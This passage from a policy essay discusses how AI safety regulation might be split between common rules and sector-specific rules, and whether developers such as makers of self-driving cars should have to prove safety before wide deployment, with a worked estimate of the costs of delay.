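Rules about people's incentives can probably apply across sectors too. The breast implant maker PIP chose and paid its auditor, Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA, and polluting factories in Gujarat hired the people who measured their smoke. The engineering problems had little in common, but in all three cases the examiners had something to lose by objecting. A law could therefore require every sector to separate auditors' pay from their findings, without addressing the technology in each one.

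Numerical requirements transfer badly between sectors. British nuclear designers assume that nobody will act for 30 minutes after a fault, but a hospital patient deprived of oxygen can suffer brain damage within a few minutes. Even standards derived from IEC 61508 changed its numbers. ISO 26262, for example, replaced the SILs with its own levels. These standards show that sectors can share a method but use separate scales, though nobody has measured how many accidents the standards have prevented.

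Test results transfer least well between sectors. The pneumonia network did clearly worse on X-rays from another hospital system, so a good result in a hospital is little evidence of how a system would perform in a power station. This limits techUK's idea of reusable evidence. A supplier can reuse facts about the product, such as its version, the origin of its training data and its known weaknesses, but each customer still has to test the product on its own patients or equipment.

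The National Academies committee takes a position between the two sides, concluding that engineers need new standards both for problems common to all sectors and for problems specific to one. It also concluded that harmonising the general AI standards with each field's safety standards is essential. TS 22440 could do this if it works as planned, because it adds AI requirements to the standards engineers already use.

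The examples above support this position better than they support a single law or completely separate rules. They also suggest that common rules can define terms and require a hazard analysis, an independent audit and incident reports that name shared components, while sector rules should define safe states, response times, acceptable risk and sufficient evidence. Where the two conflict, the sector regulator should be able to replace a common requirement with one that protects people at least as well, but should have to publish its reasons. The EU's amendment contains a similar test for Section A products, but gives the decision to the Commission.

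The committee also wants an independent, publicly funded body to receive reports of crashes and near misses in each field. That would be a large improvement for most fields. But if each field has its own body and they don't exchange reports, a fault in a model used in all four could still look like four isolated incidents.

### Proof of safety before broad use

In its more demanding proposal, the committee says manufacturers should show that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used, instead of leaving investigators to find problems after accidents. Regulation of nuclear plants and riskier medical devices already works roughly this way. It would be a major change for cars in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The committee suggests an equivalent of a driving test, in which a qualified observer checks that a car can perform set skills in different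 light and weather. Experts would keep changing the scenarios so that companies could not design their cars to pass a known test.

This approach causes delay, which can also hurt people. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. If such cars would drive 200 million miles a year, keeping them off the road for a year would lead to about 40 more serious crashes. Suppose instead that a new company's car has five times the human rate of serious crashes. Over the same distance, it would cause about 168 more than human drivers would. If a new car had to be one of these two kinds, and a year of tests could show which, the delay would prevent more harm than it caused whenever the chance that the car was the dangerous kind was above about 19 percent.

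For a company with a long, well-documented record, the chance is probably much lower than that, and a year's delay would be hard to justify. For a newcomer with a few thousand test miles, it could easily be higher. A duty to prove safety first should therefore depend on how much a developer wants to expand. A company asking to go from 20 cars to 100 needs to prove much less than one asking to go from 100 to 10,000.

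Every sector can have the same duty to prove that its systems are safe, though the proof would differ by sector. In the United States, the FDA already requires such proof for many medical devices, but Congress would have to change the law before NHTSA could require it for cars in general.
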